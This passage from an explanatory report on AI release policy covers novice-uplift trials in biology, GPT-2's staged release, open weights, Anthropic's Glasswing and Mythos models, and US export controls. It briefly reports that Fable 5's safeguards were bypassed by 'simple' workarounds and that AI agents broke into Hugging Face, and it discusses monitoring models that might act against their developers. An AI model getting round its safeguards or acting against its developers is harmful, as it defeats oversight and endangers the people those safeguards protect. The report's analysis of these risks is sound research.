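Researchers have begun to use randomized trials to test whether AI can supply those skills, which is a question about marginal risk. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

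The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The five tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy and resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

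*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured something different, how well novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. The results of the two studies look very different:

| What novices did | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |
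| Average accuracy on computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Average score on a coding task about DNA fragments | 78% | 17% |
| Average score on long written answers about virology | 53% | 58% |

Only nine people finished the central laboratory tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was not statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The result for all participants is safer to rely on, because attendance might depend on how well someone was doing. People with AI also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

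Novices in the computer study were about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it, at 18 percent compared with 5 percent. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds: 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 18 percent is odds of about 1 to 4.6. The increase in accuracy is still far larger than any effect in the laboratory.

One explanation is that a chatbot can answer questions but can't do the physical lab work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how a movement should look. The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave the wrong sequences or materials, so people with AI placed their first orders sooner but got them right about as often as people without it. By the eighth week,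 AI users thought the models had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped.

The laboratory trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, they therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the central tasks by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35.

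If 1,000 novices like these tried the central tasks without AI, about 66 would succeed at the internet group's rate. With AI, the estimate is about 87, with a range of about 45 to 155. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make laboratory virology easy for beginners, but it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which experts had thought people had to learn from a mentor. If people can already learn some of these skills from the public internet, an AI model may add less risk than people fear, but the total risk is higher.

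### What such tests show about determined adversaries

The participants had some advantages over a determined attacker and some disadvantages. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy suspicious materials, hide what they were doing or connect the separate tasks into one project. But they worked alone, for four hours a day, and agreed not to study at home, whereas an attacker could spend years on the project and recruit friends.

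The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques, but Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" may contain more biology graduates than beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can ask a model better questions and recognize a wrong answer, so a trial of novices could miss the people AI helps most.

An average can also hide rare individuals. Suppose AI would let one novice in 1,000 do something dangerous that no novice could do before. A group of 77 would include no such person about 93 percent of the time, and the trial would find nothing. A million users would include about a thousand such people, though few of them would want to hurt anyone.

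The models have also improved. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI could do. A stronger model might make fewer of the DNA sequence mistakes that were one of the main obstacles in 2025, and the trial's estimate becomes less useful with each release.

Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. They can prove that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attempt to get past one proves only that this tester couldn't do it with the time and money available. The Evo 2 team measured its model as released, which shows what an ordinary user would get from it but not what a skilled team could make it do. The result is still useful because a removable safeguard may deter casual misuse, as in Commey's model.

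A trial of undergraduates also provides little evidence about what a group with trained scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo, could do with AI today. In a more relevant test, trained biologists would have the best current models, a budget and several months to work on a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, and would be compared with equally skilled people who had no AI.

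## What happened when AI models were released, staged or withheld

Since 2019, developers have announced several times that an AI model was too dangerous to release freely. Unlike the experiments on safeguards, these cases involve real attackers, defenders and governments. But as with the nuclear and pathogen records, nobody can rerun them with the opposite policy.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numerical weights a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

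Solaiman and colleagues explain that the delays gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research institutions examined the full model before its release. People surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small improvement over the August version made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

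By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. It found these conversations hard to arrange because it didn't know whom to approach at other organizations about unpublished research.

Soon afterward, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. The students wanted to show that a malicious group could replicate it easily, which they thought made partial publication futile. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one month common for software flaws. OpenAI had also kept its training data private, so the students built a substitute called OpenWebText. Four years later, people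 were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that generates and detects fake news, argued for openness. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, team member Rowan Zellers wrote that existing models were too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage. He argued that a serious adversary could build a better model, since training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, and that researchers needed the weights to develop defenses. Zellers also complained that OpenAI had shown journalists its best model, while researchers working against disinformation at first got only a demonstration of a weaker one.

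In practice, the Grover team behaved much like OpenAI. It published its code and smaller models but gave the largest model only to research teams that applied, and it accepted more than 30 of them. It published the largest model's weights several months later. Zellers admitted that checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules without consulting anyone.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no instructions or code for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Larger language models had appeared since August, but OpenAI kept to its staged release schedule so that other developers would have a complete example to study.

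Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that delaying GPT-2's release had done little good because the model was so easy to replicate, but that the delay might set a useful precedent.

### Hosted models and open weights

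Few developers followed the precedent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, most tested a model, added safeguards and then released it. OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an interface it controlled. Stability AI tried to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first and publish the weights later, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

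Other companies published their weights from the start. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) examined the record up to July 2025. A 2024 estimate put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and DeepSeek then narrowed the gap. New models also spread quickly. Five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

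Publication also made the developers' own rules hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Two releases in May 2025 allow a rough comparison of open and closed models. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which in July outscored Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. If R1 was equally dangerous, Anthropic's precautions could stop only people who couldn't or wouldn't download R1. But Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests of weapons risk, so R1 may have been better at programming and worse at biology. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

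Governments were slow to respond. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Alibaba and DeepSeek were mainly publishing open weights, though observers wondered whether the Chinese government would eventually stop them to protect national interests. The US had no binding rules on open weights, and a senior White House adviser seemed to want the country to lead in open-weight models. A year later, after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, some US officials were calling for limits on access to Chinese models.

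### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. Clark, who had publicly explained OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, was by then an Anthropic co-founder. This time the company could cite what the model had already done. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

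Anthropic chose who could use the model. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, alongside the 40 or so other organizations. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

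Choosing defenders this way protects the most people per partner, but it leaves out nearly everyone who runs a computer network. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these they had repaired. It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The figures in this table come from that update, from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard that an engineer posted to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) and from the November dashboard by Anthropic (2026):

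| Flaws reported to open-source projects | Reported | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical severity, by May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities, by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Anthropic said the figures were low in May because the projects were still early in their 90-day deadlines, some had made repairs without announcing them, and the volunteers who maintain the software were overloaded. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

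The deadlines for the May reports had passed by November, but the backlog of unpatched flaws had grown. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms that need no patch. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models.

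Companies that searched their own software did much better. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. These flaws may have been easier to fix, and the companies didn't have to persuade a volunteer to fix them. This supports the formal models' finding that defenders gain more from repairing flaws faster than from finding more of them.

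### Disputes over what the project achieved

In November, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security company VulnCheck had counted only 217 fixes after seven months. VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date, so either the ledger is incomplete or the two count different things. Neither figure includes the partners' work on their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs to Firefox, so 217 is certainly too low for the project as a whole.

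VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a stronger case about the trend. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws but only 15 fixes to its records. The number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck attributes to somebody else being more likely to find a flaw first the longer it waits.

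If all the duplicates are among the 7,349 flaws in the public ledger, they make up about 23 percent of it. That would be well above the 12.7 percent rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found in 2017, and it would support Anthropic's decision to shorten its disclosure deadlines. But such a sudden jump may also mean that Anthropic had only just started labeling duplicates, and it doesn't show whether any attackers found the same flaws.

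Anthropic and its critics also disagree about the quality of its findings. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Both results could be accurate, because Anthropic's 94 percent figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix, such as those an attacker could rarely reach. The newer service also leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

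The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic said it withheld them because publishing unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. It partly addresses Schneier's complaint with its ledger, where it publishes a code computed from the details of each flaw. When Anthropic later reveals those details, anyone can check that they match the code. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the code, much as Hooke's anagram did for his law of springs, but it doesn't show that another model couldn't have found the same flaw.

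### Public release and the government's orders

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The public model, Claude Fable 5, passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

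Nine weeks is shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' game. At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a nine-week window succeeds only about a third of the time. Eighteen days before the release, open-source projects were known to have patched 6 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. But the release ended the defenders' advantage only if attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

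On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards and give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the known workarounds "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones. If so, the order removed only one source of the danger.

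Anthropic could obey the order only because it had never published the models' weights. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had made it for. Some trusted US organizations were allowed to use it again two weeks later. The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The newspaper called this the first major case of the US applying export controls directly to AI models rather than to chips.

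Earlier in June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. On June 26 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, TechCentral reports. At first only a small group of vetted partners got access, and OpenAI named them to the government but not to the public. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks. The system was voluntary, but the government was still keeping a rival's models off the market when OpenAI agreed to the delay, which might have made the request hard to refuse.

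Google announced on September 30 that it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Who chooses the users

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It said the restrictions would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, international partners and cybersecurity professionals, and should not become permanent. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea," but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* notes that others also criticized the government's vetting.

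Companies that choose who gets early access to a model face a similar complaint, since they can pick friendly users. Anthropic, for example, chose Glasswing's partners itself. Five years earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make this choice. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access to the next model. The board might also choose a wider range of testers than the developer would, and so discover more of the ways people might use the model. It would need secure access to unreleased models, and it would have to decide quickly if exclusive periods were as short as Glasswing's, which lasted nine weeks.

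Restrictions like these matter less if rivals have similar models. Developers rarely test whether their models are true equivalents, so the last column of this table lists the closest available evidence:

| Model | Who restricted it | How long | Sign of a comparable model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI | 9 months | More than five replicas within 6 months, and a public one soon after |
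| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 came out | The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 after 11 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 18 days | Anthropic said that other public models had similar workarounds |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Weeks, as OpenAI expected | Fable 5 had come out 17 days earlier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | From September 30 | Fable 5 had been available again since July |

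In early June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The government's concern about GPT-5.6 suggests that at least one rival had one much sooner, but officials may have been worried about different abilities. If the gap between leading US companies is about 11 weeks, one company can give defenders a long head start only if its rivals restrict their models too, as happened in June at the government's request.

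### Models that stay inside the company

By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' unreleased models, which were far more powerful than the public ones, could be released safely, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

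People can benefit from a model they can't use themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof. Seger and colleagues suggested the same arrangement for drug discovery, but under it the company decides which problems the model works on.

A model can also cause harm without being released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models, so withholding those models from customers didn't prevent the attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Restricting who can use a model can prevent misuse by outsiders, but preventing the model from acting against its developer's wishes takes other safeguards, such as monitoring and secure computers.

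### A proposal for releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only as widely as the evidence of safety justifies. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. A developer would test each model against specific threats and then choose how to release it:

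- Anyone could download a model that falls below the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific benefits, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already vet researchers in this way.
- Other users could experiment with such a model in a "sandbox," a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.
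- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and then most of the world would go without them.

Models in the second tier could leak, as LLaMA did. Sandboxes avoid this, but somebody has to fund and monitor them. They also leave users dependent on the model's owner, and many people choose open weights to avoid that dependence.

More models could move into the first tier if developers found safeguards that still work after a model is published. Özcan and colleagues describe early-stage research on making models resist tampering, encrypting their parameters so that only authorized users can alter them, and making them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it to a new task, and standard tests often miss the change.

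The larger obstacle is that one company can publish what another considers dangerous. Özcan and colleagues hope that safety institutes in different countries will agree on common standards, but the institutes have different priorities, and most existing commitments are voluntary. If DeepSeek and Moonshot stayed out, the scheme would mainly restrict developers who were already cautious. It could still give those developers a consistent way to decide, and give governments a standard to enforce later.

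### Why little harm may follow a release

As with recombinant DNA, if no disaster follows after a developer restricts a model, the restriction or the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. Later events sometimes help show which explanation is right. Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019, so OpenAI's restriction can't explain a lack of misuse after that date. Either OpenAI had exaggerated the model's danger, or people misused it without being caught.

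Misuse of GPT-2 would have been hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote 10 of the 10,000 articles on a website, the detector would flag nine or ten of GPT-2's articles and about 500 written by people. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Finding "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore meant less than it would have for a danger that leaves obvious traces, such as an epidemic.

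For Glasswing, VulnCheck traced 442 cataloged flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck concluded that Anthropic's warnings weren't holding up, but its count covers only flaws that Anthropic found and generally reported to the people who could fix them before telling the public. Anthropic warned mainly about attackers who would use a similar model to find flaws themselves, and those flaws wouldn't be on VulnCheck's list. The low number is evidence against a narrower fear, that sending thousands of reports to overworked volunteers would soon give attackers a supply of known but unfixed flaws.

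The 18 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provide even less evidence, because attackers and defenders lost access to the models at the same time and the interruption was too short to show up in most records of attacks or repairs.

Staged release is meant to reduce guesswork by letting developers see how people use a weaker model before they release a stronger one. That works if danger grows gradually, as it seemed to with GPT-2, whose credibility score rose by less than a point over its last three versions. It works badly when an ability appears suddenly, as it did between Opus 4.6, which produced two working attacks on Firefox, and Mythos Preview, which produced 181. Even a careful record of how people had misused Opus 4.6 would have given little warning of what Mythos Preview could do.
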